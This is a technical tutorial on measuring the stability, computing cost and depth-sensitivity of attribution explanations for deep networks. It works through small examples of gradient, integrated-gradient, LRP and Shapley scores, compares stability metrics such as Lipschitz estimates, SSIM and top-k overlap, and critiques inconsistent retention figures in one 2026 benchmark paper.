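# How to measure the stability, computing cost and depth-sensitivity of explanations of deep networks

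## What is being explained, and the three properties to test

A deep neural network is a function made of many simple layers. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns numbers, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Training sets the weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside the layers. A large network has millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why the network labeled a photograph "cat". Explainable AI methods try to explain such outputs in other ways. They most commonly produce an explanation map, or attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to the output. A feature is a pixel in an image or a token (a word or piece of a word) in text. For a photograph, the scores form a heatmap.

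People act on these maps. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) mentions researchers who used them to classify whale sounds better and to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. But a map comes from a second computation, which can go wrong on its own, and readers seldom check it. An odd map may come from a flawed network or a flawed explanation method, and looking at the map does not settle which. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation. The review found 362 publications that propose measures for explanations and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Eighteen of these groups directly address whether an explanation reflects the network's real reasoning, and one concerns efficiency.

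### A network as a chain of layers

The plainest deep network passes its input through n layers in a row. Write h_0 = x for the input, a list of d numbers. Layer l then computes

h_l = ReLU(W_l h_(l−1))

where W_l is a matrix of trained weights and ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero. Each number in h_l is the activation of one unit. Sixt and colleagues use this notation and fold the biases, constants that a layer adds, into W_l; this amounts to giving each layer one extra input fixed at 1. In practice the last layer usually omits the ReLU, so that its outputs can be negative. Those outputs, the logits, number one per class. The chain is less special than it looks: Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that convolution and average pooling, the staple operations of image networks, also come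 down to matrix multiplication.

Layer l is deeper than layer m when l is greater than m, meaning that it is nearer the output. Some papers say "later" or "top" instead. A forward pass, which computes the output from the input, reaches the deepest layer last, while a backward pass, which computes gradients from the output back to the input, reaches it first. The last layer computes the logits for "cat" and "dog" from the same activations h_(n−1), and only the row of W_n differs between them, so the final comparison between the two classes takes place in this layer.

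An explanation is also a function. Given an input x, the network f and one chosen output c, E(x) returns d scores, following the definition of attribution in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017). The choice of c matters because the evidence for "cat" may differ from the evidence for "dog". The network itself also matters, not just the function it computes, because two networks with different weights can agree on every possible input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues that two such networks should also have the same explanations, a requirement it calls implementation invariance. Gradients meet this requirement, but some of the methods below do not. The requirement makes sense for questions about inputs and outputs, but little sense for an explanation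 that names internal parts, because that explanation has to describe how the two networks differ.

### How the methods compute their scores

One small function is enough to try most of the methods by hand:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 4), at the input (1, 6)

The sum inside is 2 + 6 − 4 = 4, so the unit is active and the output is 4.

The gradient gives, for each feature, how fast the output rises as the feature rises. Here it is (2, 1), the two weights. In a deep chain, one backward pass computes it by multiplying the weight matrices of all the layers, with zeros in place of inactive units. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which yields (2, 6) and reverses the order of the two features. Both orders are valid. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model of capital after ten years, 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are two investments. The slopes show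 that an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into x2. Yet someone who put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2 gets $105,000 of the final capital from x1 and $10,000 from x2. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient-times-input scores add up exactly to the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state this only for linear functions, which is too narrow. In the small example, the scores add up to 8, and the bias of −4 accounts for the difference from the output.

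Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ (a neutral input such as a black image) to the input x, and multiplies each component of the average by x_i − x′_i. From the baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are α·(1, 6), with α running from 0 to 1. The sum inside the ReLU is 8α − 4, so the unit is inactive for the first half of the line. The average gradient is therefore (1, ½) and the scores are (1, 3). The scores add up to 4, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. Integrated gradients always has this property, which is called completeness. Averaging also fixes a problem with using only the gradient at x. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0, although x alone raised the output. Integrated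 gradients gives x the full score of 1. However, the scores depend on the baseline. For the product x1·x2 at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey obtain (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from (1, 0). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes published counterexamples to the original claims that the axioms uniquely determine the method, and provides four repaired sets of axioms.

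Other methods keep the backward pass but change its rules. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). The chosen output starts with relevance equal to its own value. Each unit k then passes its relevance R_k to the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed on the forward pass:

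R_i = Σ_k [ a_i·w_ik / Σ_h a_h·w_hk ] · R_k

Here a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ik is the weight from i to k. Without biases, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) shows, so the input scores add up to the output. Conserving the total is a weak constraint. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies it but gives every feature the same sign, whether the feature raised or lowered the output.

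For this reason, LRP is a family of rules. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by nearly zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that on ReLU networks it reproduces gradient times input; in the small example it gives (2, 6) and leaves −4 with the bias. The z⁺-rule counts only positive contributions, so it drops the bias and divides the output of 4 in the ratio 2 to 6, giving (1, 3). Practitioners often use different rules at different layers. A recent version, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), sends relevance through the graph of operations that frameworks such as PyTorch already record to compute gradients. Guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network belong to the same broad family and discard negative signals at every ReLU on the way back. Researchers dispute what such maps mean. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through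 Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that they reflect which input information the network used, rather than scoring the inputs.

Grad-CAM uses the activations of one layer, normally the last convolutional one. Each channel k in that layer is a coarse grid A^k showing where in the image some pattern occurs. The method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel and averages it over the grid to get a weight α_k. The resulting map is ReLU(Σ_k α_k·A^k), enlarged to image size. It is blurry because the grid is small, only 7 by 7 in ResNet-50, for example. The gradient passes through only the layers deeper than the chosen one, while the shallower layers affect the map through the activations.

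Perturbation methods need no backward pass. Occlusion sets one feature, or one patch of an image, to a neutral value and records how far the output falls. Without x1, the small function gives ReLU(6 − 4) = 2, a fall of 2. Without x2, it gives ReLU(2 − 4) = 0, a fall of 4, so the scores are (2, 4). LIME switches off many random subsets of features, records the outputs and fits a simple, usually linear, model to them, giving more weight to the samples closest to the original. The fitted coefficients are the scores. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average what a feature adds to the output over every order in which the features could be added. If x1 is added first, it contributes 0 and x2 then contributes 4. If x2 is added first, each contributes 2. The averages are 1 for x1 and 3 for x2.

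| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Total (output: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input; LRP with the ε-rule | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients; LRP with the z⁺-rule; Shapley values | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The agreement in the last row does not hold for every function. Sundararajan and colleagues report that for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give all the credit to x1, while Shapley values split it evenly. They concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

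All of these are post-hoc explanations, applied to a network that was trained without regard to being explained. Structural explanations start from the network's own structure. Some are built into the architecture. For example, a designer can make a network first score a few nameable concepts, such as stripes or wings, and then add up the scores with visible weights, so that the weighted concepts both produce the output and explain it. Class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, similarly requires a network that ends in an averaging layer and a linear layer, and uses the linear weights to produce its map. Other structural explanations identify parts of an ordinary trained network. A circuit is a small set of units and connections that researchers think carries out a given behaviour. The usual test is to disable everything else and see whether the behaviour remains. Conductance lies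 between post-hoc and structural explanations. It extends integrated gradients to hidden units, and the scores of all the units in one layer again add up to the change in output. For structural explanations, E(x) returns concepts or parts instead of feature scores, but one can still examine its stability, computing cost and depth-sensitivity.

### Stability, cost and depth-sensitivity

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. If two scans of one patient, taken minutes apart, produce the same diagnosis but different heatmaps, a doctor has no reason to act on either heatmap. The small function shows how this can happen. At (1, 1.99) its unit is inactive and the gradient is (0, 0). At (1, 2.01) the gradient is (2, 1), though the output has risen only from 0 to 0.01. Integrated gradients barely change between the two points,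 from (0, 0) to about (0.005, 0.005). Dembinsky and colleagues list consistency as a separate property, meaning that repeated runs on the same input give the same explanation. LIME can lack consistency because it samples at random, so two runs on the same image may disagree.

Researchers measure the computing cost of an explanation mainly in forward and backward passes through the network. It determines whether a bank can explain every loan it refuses or only a sample of them. The gradient and LRP need one forward and one backward pass, occlusion needs a forward pass for every feature or patch, and exact Shapley values need the network's output for all 2^d subsets of d features. Ancona and colleagues cite a perturbation method that can take hours on a single image.

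Depth-sensitivity is how much an explanation depends on what the deeper layers compute. The study that mapped evidence for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans used a version of LRP that follows the z⁺-rule. Sixt and colleagues tested the same rule on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, by making one map for "Persian cat" and another for "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph. After normalisation the two maps were almost identical. If a brain map behaves this way, a clinician could read it as evidence for the disease when a map of evidence for health would look just the same. How often this happens depends on the rule and the network, so a verdict on LRP as a whole means little. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as a method whose maps change as they should when the trained weights are replaced with random ones, but the evidence they tabulate is for the ε-rule, and Sixt and colleagues found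 that the z⁺-rule fails the same test.

### Why none of the three is faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network really uses. Most readers of a heatmap take it for granted, but it is the hardest property to establish because no one has the true scores to compare with. Wang and colleagues explain that there are d unknown scores and only one known output, so infinitely many lists of scores add up correctly. Different methods do produce different scores. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, show nine maps of one bird photograph that vary widely, and say it is unresolved which methods are faithful. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

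Part of the trouble is that a list of scores gives each feature only one number. In the small example, removing x1 lowers the output by 2, removing x2 lowers it by 4, and removing both lowers it by 4. No two scores can match all three effects, because scores of 2 and 4 add up to 6. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the methods they study, the scores match the effect of removing every possible subset of features only if the network behaves as a linear function. A list of scores is therefore at best faithful to some chosen question about the network, such as how removing one feature at a time changes the output.

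Stability, cost and depth-sensitivity are easier to measure than faithfulness, but a method can do well on all three without being faithful. Suppose a method seeds a random-number generator with the weights of all the layers and returns d numbers as the explanation. These numbers contain no information about which features the network used. However, they are the same for every input, so the explanation is perfectly stable, and generating them requires no pass through the network. They also change completely when the weights of any layer change, however deep, so a test that replaces trained weights with random ones would show that the method is sensitive to depth.

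A faithful explanation can be unstable, because the network itself may treat two similar inputs differently. For example, the gradient's jump at (1, 2) correctly reflects a change in the network's slope there. A faithful explanation can also take a lot of computation. But it can hardly be insensitive to depth, at least where the deeper layers contribute substantially to the prediction. Sixt and colleagues argue that a map that does not depend on the last layer cannot explain the prediction faithfully, since that layer produces the prediction. Insensitivity to depth is therefore much stronger evidence against a method than instability or high computing cost, though depth-sensitivity alone is only weak evidence that a method is faithful.

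An explanation method can also do well on one of the three properties and badly on another. Guided backpropagation takes a single backward pass, but Deng and colleagues cite a proof that it does little more than recover the input image. Such a map changes about as little as the image does, so it appears stable, but it reflects almost nothing of the deeper layers. The plain gradient also takes one backward pass and does involve every layer, but it can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. SmoothGrad addresses this by averaging the gradient over N copies of the input with random noise added, which takes N times as much computation. Exact Shapley values automatically depend on the deepest layers, because they use only the network's final outputs, but they take too much computation to be practical for an image of ordinary size.

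## Measuring how far an explanation moves when the input barely changes

A stability test takes an input x, changes it slightly to get x′, explains both in the same way and measures how far apart the two explanations are. The tester has to make several choices along the way, and these can change the result by a factor of ten or more. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a kind of change to the input, and its size.
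2. Keep only the changed inputs on which the network makes its original prediction, and report what share of them that is (the retention rate).
3. If the change moved the content of the input, as a rotation does, move the original map in the same way.
4. Compute the distance between the two maps.
5. Combine the distances, first over the changed versions of one input and then over many inputs.
6. Explain the unchanged input several times, to find out how much the method varies by itself.

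Some papers use "stability" to mean something else. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), for example, calls an explanation stable if adding a few more features to those it selects doesn't change the prediction.

### Choosing the change and its size

The simplest way to change the input is to add random noise. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) sampled 50 randomly perturbed versions of each image, changing no pixel value by more than 0.1, and averaged the results over 50 images. This kind of test shows roughly how much an explanation will move in practice when a camera sensor or measuring device adds a little noise.

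Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured the worst case by searching for the nearby input whose explanation map changes most relative to its distance from the original. Most explanation programs do not supply gradients to guide this search, so they used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial point based on the earlier ones. For a photograph of a dog, the search found an altered copy that looks almost the same. The network gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for one image and 0.7307 for the other, yet the two gradient maps were clearly different.

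Random sampling mostly misses the nearby inputs that change an explanation most. An image has well over 100,000 pixel values, so a random direction has almost no component along the worst one. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing 50 changed copies for each of 50 images. The gradient's average instability score was 0.64 with random copies and 10.51 when each copy was moved in the direction that lowered the network's score for the original class. The ranking of methods also changed, as integrated gradients looked less stable than the gradient with random copies (0.90) but more stable with the copies moved in that direction (8.99). The paper's formula does not require the prediction to stay the same, so part of the increase may come from copies that the network classified differently.

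The largest value in a sample cannot exceed the true maximum, and it tends to rise with the number of trials, so a fair comparison needs the same number of trials for each method. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP (a family of programs that estimate Shapley values), because these take longer to run. If anything, this made LIME and SHAP look more stable than they are.

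Realistic changes, such as rotation, a shift in brightness or image compression, lie between random noise and a worst-case search. Some data, such as marital status, cannot be changed by a small amount. For the COMPAS data on defendants' criminal records and demographics, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared each person with real people with similar data in a test set of about 600. This takes little computation and avoids impossible inputs, but it fails where the data are too sparse to contain similar people.

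The size of a change depends on the norm, which is the way of measuring distance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.1·√150,528, or about 39. Xu-Darme and colleagues used a Euclidean radius of 250 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is about 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both count as small changes, but the first is about 40 times as large as the second. A report of a stability test should give the norm, the input scale and the radius, and preferably results for several radii.

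### Keeping the prediction and realigning the map

If a small change to the input turns the prediction from "cat" into "dog", the explanation map ought to change too. Counting that as instability would penalise the explanation method for the network's behaviour, so the tester discards such pairs. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) includes the requirement that both inputs receive the same prediction in its definition of a neighbour, and *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) includes it in its formulas.

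The retention rate should accompany every stability score, because the remaining inputs are not a random sample. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images keep their prediction after a rotation, but only 50 do after a brightness change. Those 50 are probably the images that the network classifies most confidently. If the maps look more stable under the brightness change, the reason may be the images rather than the type of change. Comparing the two changes only on images that keep their prediction under both removes this difference.

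A network's output can change a lot even when the predicted label stays the same. For example, the probability of "cat" may fall from 0.95 to 0.40 while "cat" remains the top class. A stricter filter also limits how far the probability may move, but this lowers the retention rate and adds another threshold to justify.

Geometric changes need an extra step. Imagine an image that is a single row of five pixels, with the map (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The image moves one pixel to the right and the map becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The explanation has followed the object perfectly, but a direct comparison of the maps finds no overlap at all. The tester should first shift the original map by one pixel and then compare. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turn this into a score:

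equivariance = average over all changes g of s(E(g·x), g·E(x))

Here g·x is the changed input, g·E(x) is the original map after the same change, and s is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two maps are proportional. If the explanation lists concepts or influential training examples instead of pixels, the change can't be applied to it, so the tester compares E(g·x) with E(x). When there are too many possible changes to test them all, Crabbé and van der Schaar average over a random sample. Reordering the nodes of a graph, for instance, can allow more than 10³² possibilities.

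Their score assumes that the change leaves the network's output unchanged. This holds for networks built to ignore the change, but not for an ordinary photo classifier under a rotation of 15 degrees, which also adds black corners to the picture. In that case the tester should compare only the part of the scene that both images show, though a low score may still come partly from the network.

### How the main formulas behave on one example

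The local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divides the movement of the map by the movement of the input:

L(x) = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, for all x′ within a distance ε of x

The bars mean Euclidean length, and a higher L means less stability. L has no ideal value, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it only to compare methods. For networks with built-in concepts, their *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) divides by the change in the concepts instead of the change in the input.

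A function of two inputs shows what the ratio measures:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.5·x2, at (1.01, 1.00) and (0.99, 1.00)

The two inputs are 0.02 apart, and the output moves only from 0.51 to 0.50. At the first input the ReLU is active and the gradient is (1, −0.5). At the second it is inactive and the gradient is (0, 0.5). The two gradients differ by (1, −1), which has a length of 1.41, so the ratio is 1.41/0.02, or about 71.

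Integrated gradients from a zero baseline are no more stable here. After the origin, every point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1.01, 1.00) has x1 greater than x2, so the method averages copies of the same gradient. On the line to (0.99, 1.00), x1 is less than x2, so it averages copies of a different gradient. Integrated gradients are stable when the path crosses the boundary where a ReLU switches on, as in the earlier example ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 4), but not when the path runs alongside that boundary.

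Averaging with SmoothGrad helps. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input gives the difference x1 − x2 a standard deviation of 0.1·√2, or about 0.14. The ReLU is then active for 52.8% of the noisy copies of the first input and 47.2% of the noisy copies of the second. The average gradients are (0.528, −0.028) and (0.472, 0.028), and the ratio is about 4.

| Method | Map at (1.01, 1.00) | Map at (0.99, 1.00) | Distance | Ratio | Ratio with maps scaled to length 1 |
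|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 1.41 | 71 | 85 |
| Integrated gradients | (1.01, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 1.42 | 71 | 85 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.1 | (0.528, −0.028) | (0.472, 0.028) | 0.08 | 4 | 5.6 |

Doubling the noise to 0.2 halves the ratio again, to about 2. This agrees with *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), which proves a limit on SmoothGrad's ratio that falls as the noise grows, rises with the network's largest gradient and does not depend on the number of inputs. The smoothed map is more stable, but it describes a neighbourhood rather than the point itself. At (1.01, 1.00), for example, a tiny increase in x2 lowers the output at a rate of 0.5, yet the map gives x2 a score of almost 0. Whether that makes the map less faithful depends on the question it is meant to answer, and Yeh and colleagues found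 that moderate smoothing also improved their measure of faithfulness.

The figure of 71 comes from one pair of inputs, and L(x) asks for the worst pair. The boundary x1 = x2 lies only 0.007 from (1.01, 1.00), so the gradient jumps by 1.41 over that distance and the ratio reaches 200. For inputs still closer to the boundary, it grows without limit. Yeh and colleagues therefore prefer max-sensitivity, which leaves out the division:

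S_max(x) = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, for all x′ within a distance r of x

In the example, the gradient's max-sensitivity is 1.41 for any radius above 0.007, however close the boundary is. Max-sensitivity is finite whenever the scores are, and it is at most r times the Lipschitz estimate for the same radius r. But it does not distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual change. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that a bound on max-sensitivity does not guarantee that a map is continuous, whereas a bound on the ratio makes the two maps converge as the inputs do. Max-sensitivity values for different radii are also not comparable.

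Average-sensitivity uses the mean over the neighbours instead of the maximum. The definition comes from Bhatt and colleagues, though people often credit it, along with max-sensitivity, to Yeh and colleagues. For neighbours spread evenly over a circle of radius 0.1 around (1.01, 1.00), about 45% lie across the boundary, so the gradient's average-sensitivity is about 0.64. The mean describes the typical neighbour better than the maximum does, but it hardly changes if one neighbour in a thousand has a very different explanation.

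A map that is the same for every input gets a perfect score on all three measures, so any comparison of stability scores should include one as a control. Xu-Darme and colleagues used Fake-CAM, which is 0 in the top-left corner and 1 everywhere else.

### Allowing for changes inside the network

The three measures above look only at the input and the map, so they count against a faithful explanation that moves because the network treats x and x′ differently. Agarwal and colleagues propose three measures that allow for this. They all start from the relative change in each score, and the first divides it by the relative change in the input:

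relative input stability = max ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

The divisions inside the bars are done separately for each feature, and a small minimum keeps the denominator above zero. Relative representation stability instead divides by the relative change in a hidden layer's activations, and relative output stability divides by the change in the logits. Despite their names, all three measure instability, so higher values are worse.

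In the example, the gradient's first score falls from 1 to 0, a relative change of 1, and its second rises from −0.5 to 0.5, a relative change of 2. The vector of these two relative changes has length 2.24. The input changes by 0.02/1.01, or about 2%, so relative input stability is 113 for this pair. The output changes by 0.01, so relative output stability is 224. The hidden ReLU unit falls from 0.01 to 0, a relative change of 1, so relative representation stability is only 2.24. This last measure correctly reflects that the map jumped because a unit switched off, while relative output stability reflects only the small change in output.

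The relative measures are undefined when a score they divide by is 0. If the same two inputs are taken in the opposite order, for example, the first division is by the gradient's score of 0 for x1. Black pixels also put zeros in the denominator of the input measure, and inactive units do so in the representation measure. Programmers usually replace these zeros with a small constant, but the result can then depend mostly on that constant. The measures therefore suit tables of data with few zeros better than images or maps in which most scores are 0.

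Xu-Darme and colleagues instead treat each map as a list of slopes and use it to predict the output halfway between x and x′. They then divide the difference between the two predictions by the distance between the inputs. In the example, the halfway point is (1.00, 1.00). The gradient at the first input predicts 0.51 − 0.01 = 0.50 there, and the gradient at the second also predicts 0.50. The difference is 0, so the gradient is perfectly stable for this pair by this measure. An all-zero map predicts 0.51 from one side and 0.50 from the other, which gives 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. In their experiment with random copies, Fake-CAM scored 3.70 and the gradient scored 0.00 to two decimals.

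The measure detects constant maps by testing whether the map predicts the output, which is closer to faithfulness than to stability. With random copies, it ranked seven methods in the same order as one of the correctness measures in the same study. It also favours methods whose scores are slopes. Grad-CAM and the z⁺-rule of layer-wise relevance propagation produce scores with a different meaning, and they may do poorly only for that reason.

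### Scaling the maps and comparing their patterns

The Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity depend on the scale of a map's scores. If a method doubles all its scores, both measures double, though the heatmap looks the same. To compare methods, Yeh and colleagues first scale every map to a length of 1. The distance between two maps is then 0 if they are identical, 1.41 if they are at right angles (a cosine similarity of 0), and 2 if they are exact opposites. On ImageNet photographs, they report an average max-sensitivity of 1.16 for gradient times input and 0.59 after smoothing. The first figure is closer to the distance between unrelated maps than to that between identical ones. Their appendix reports 2.32 for the gradient on images of handwritten digits. Maps of length 1 cannot be that far apart, so this figure must use a different scaling and can't be compared with the other two.

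Scaling also changes the result within one method. In the worked example, it raises the gradient's ratio from 71 to 85, because the second map is shorter and scaling enlarges it. Scaling distorts nearly empty maps much more. When the function ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 4) was barely active, integrated gradients gave (0.005, 0.005), a negligible change from (0, 0). Scaled to length 1, this becomes (0.71, 0.71), which looks like strong evidence, and the zero map cannot be scaled. Taking absolute values, as many programs do before drawing a heatmap, lowers the gradient's ratio from 71 to 50, because the second score is then 0.5 in both maps. A tester should therefore apply the same scaling that users will see and give the unscaled result beside it.

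Other measures compare the pattern of the maps instead of their size. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score by its rank. If no scores are tied, it is

ρ = Σ_j (r_j − r̄)(r′_j − r̄) / Σ_j (r_j − r̄)²

where r_j and r′_j are the ranks of feature j in the two maps and r̄ is the average rank. It runs from −1 for a reversed order, through about 0 for unrelated maps, to 1 for the same order. The gradient's two scores change places in the worked example, so ρ is −1, while SmoothGrad keeps their order and gets 1. Rank correlation ignores how large the scores are. In a heatmap with a few strong pixels and 100,000 faint ones, the order of the faint ones largely determines the result, though no reader would notice it.

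The sign of ρ matters too. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) compare maps from networks trained on different parts of the data, and choose the distance 1 − |ρ| after trying six measures. This distance is 0 for the gradient in the worked example, because taking the absolute value gives a complete reversal the same score as perfect agreement. The distance 1 − ρ is therefore safer for a stability test.

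Structural similarity (SSIM), which engineers devised to judge the quality of images, compares the maps in small windows:

SSIM = (2·μ1·μ2 + c1)(2·σ12 + c2) / [(μ1² + μ2² + c1)(σ1² + σ2² + c2)]

Here μ1 and μ2 are the average scores of the two maps within a window, σ1² and σ2² are their variances, σ12 is their covariance, and c1 and c2 are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. Unlike rank correlation, SSIM depends on where the scores are in the map. But it is 1 in any window where both maps are flat and equally dark, so two maps that highlight different small spots on a dark background can score highly because most windows contain only background. Testers usually rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 before computing SSIM, which can make this worse because a single extreme pixel pushes everything else into a narrow, nearly flat range.

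Top-k overlap concentrates on the features that readers look at. If T and T′ are the sets of the k highest-scoring features in the two maps, it is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

J = |T ∩ T′| / |T ∪ T′|

Top-k overlap ignores the order of features within the top k and everything ranked below them, so a feature that slips from place k to place k + 1 counts the same as one that drops to last place. The overlap expected by chance also depends on k. Two random maps have an expected overlap of about 0.11 for the top 20% of features, the share used in one of the tests in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020), but only about 0.0003 for the top 100 of 150,528 features. An overlap of 0.1 is therefore no better than chance in the first case and far above it in the second.

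All of these measures can count similarity between the images as similarity between the explanations. Gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply by the input, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets a score of 0 in both maps. Fel and colleagues warn that this can make maps look alike for reasons unrelated to the network. Repeating the test without the multiplication shows how much of the agreement comes from the image.

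### Combining the results and measuring the method's own randomness

Each input now has a set of distances, one for every changed copy that passed the filter. The maximum suits questions about manipulation or guarantees, and the mean suits questions about ordinary use. Bhatt and colleagues define the mean version, average-sensitivity, as a sum of distances over the permitted neighbours, each weighted by the neighbour's probability. After filtering, the weights must be rescaled to add up to 1. Otherwise each discarded neighbour counts as a distance of zero, and a retention rate of 10% makes the method look ten times as stable as it is.

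The second round of averaging, over inputs, can hide failures. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) gives an example from a related test, which corrupts the 15% of data points that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the network's score falls. The average drop of 0.66 looks good, but of the four samples shown, two had a large drop and two had almost none, apparently because the explanation had missed what the network used. A stability report should likewise show the spread over inputs, for example the median and the worst 5%, as well as the mean.

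The last step, explaining the same unchanged input several times, matters for LIME, SmoothGrad and most estimates of Shapley values, because a tester can easily mistake their random variation for a response to the change in the input. The step is unnecessary for the plain gradient.

In the worked example, SmoothGrad's ratio of 4 assumes infinitely many noisy copies. With 50 copies, the share on which the ReLU is active varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Two runs on the same input then typically give maps about 0.14 apart, more than the 0.08 that the change in the input causes. A tester who draws fresh noise for each input would typically get a ratio near 8 instead of 4, and would need about 16,000 copies to reduce the random part to a tenth of the real movement. Using the same noise for both inputs removes most of the random part, but it also hides variation that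 users will meet when they run the method themselves, so the ratios with shared and fresh noise are both worth reporting.

Random variation often affects even the top of a ranking. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), researchers ran two sampling methods for Shapley values 50 times on each input, using networks trained on data such as census and bank records. On more than a quarter of the inputs, they could not confirm even the top-ranked feature at an allowed error rate of 5%. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) treat each score as a distribution and work out how far down the ranking the order remains reliable. If only the first three places are reliable on an unchanged input, a change in fourth place on x′ is not evidence of instability.

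### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, April 2026) combines many of these steps in one protocol. The protocol applies one of five fixed changes to an image and discards the pair if the top class differs. It then compares the two maps by SSIM, Spearman correlation and the overlap of the top 100 features, and reports each score and their average. The paper applies the protocol to integrated gradients, GradientSHAP (a related method that samples baselines), Grad-CAM and LIME, on four networks and three image datasets (ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO).

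The filter itself was not new, but Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report the retention rate for each kind of change, which earlier studies seldom did:

| Change | Setting | Mean retention | Range over networks and datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 15 degrees | 30.9% | 0.0–88.1% |
| Translation | 20 pixels sideways | 0.1% | 0.0–0.6% |
| Brightness | multiplied by 1.5 | 0.8% | 0.0–9.0% |
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation 0.15 | 34.5% | 0.0–94.4% |
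| JPEG compression | quality 40 | 1.0% | 0.0–11.7% |

A second table in the paper gives average retention as 11.5% for CIFAR-10, 63.3% for ImageNet and 28.9% for COCO. The two tables cannot both be right. Even if ImageNet had the highest retention in the range for every change, its average would be only (88.1 + 0.6 + 9.0 + 94.4 + 11.7)/5, or 40.8%. The overall averages also differ, at 13.5% in the first table and 34.6% in the second. Without ImageNet, the second table's average is still 20.2%.

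Other figures conflict too. The paper gives 553 as the smallest number of pairs left in any condition, but translation kept at most 0.6% of the images, which is only 240 of the 40,000 in the largest dataset. The paper also reports an average Grad-CAM score of 0.722 on ImageNet, but a lowest score of 0.790 among the four networks. The retention rate for translation is also suspicious. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that small shifts mostly leave the predictions of deep networks unchanged, and a shift of 20 pixels in 224 should not change 999 predictions in every 1,000.

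Two design choices add to the doubt about Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's results. For COCO, they replaced the last layer of each network with a new 80-class layer and describe no training for it. If they did not train it, the predictions that the filter relies on are arbitrary. They also compare maps after rotation and translation without realigning them. They conclude that geometric changes (average score 0.497) disturb explanations more than changes in brightness or noise (0.557), but misalignment alone could produce that gap.

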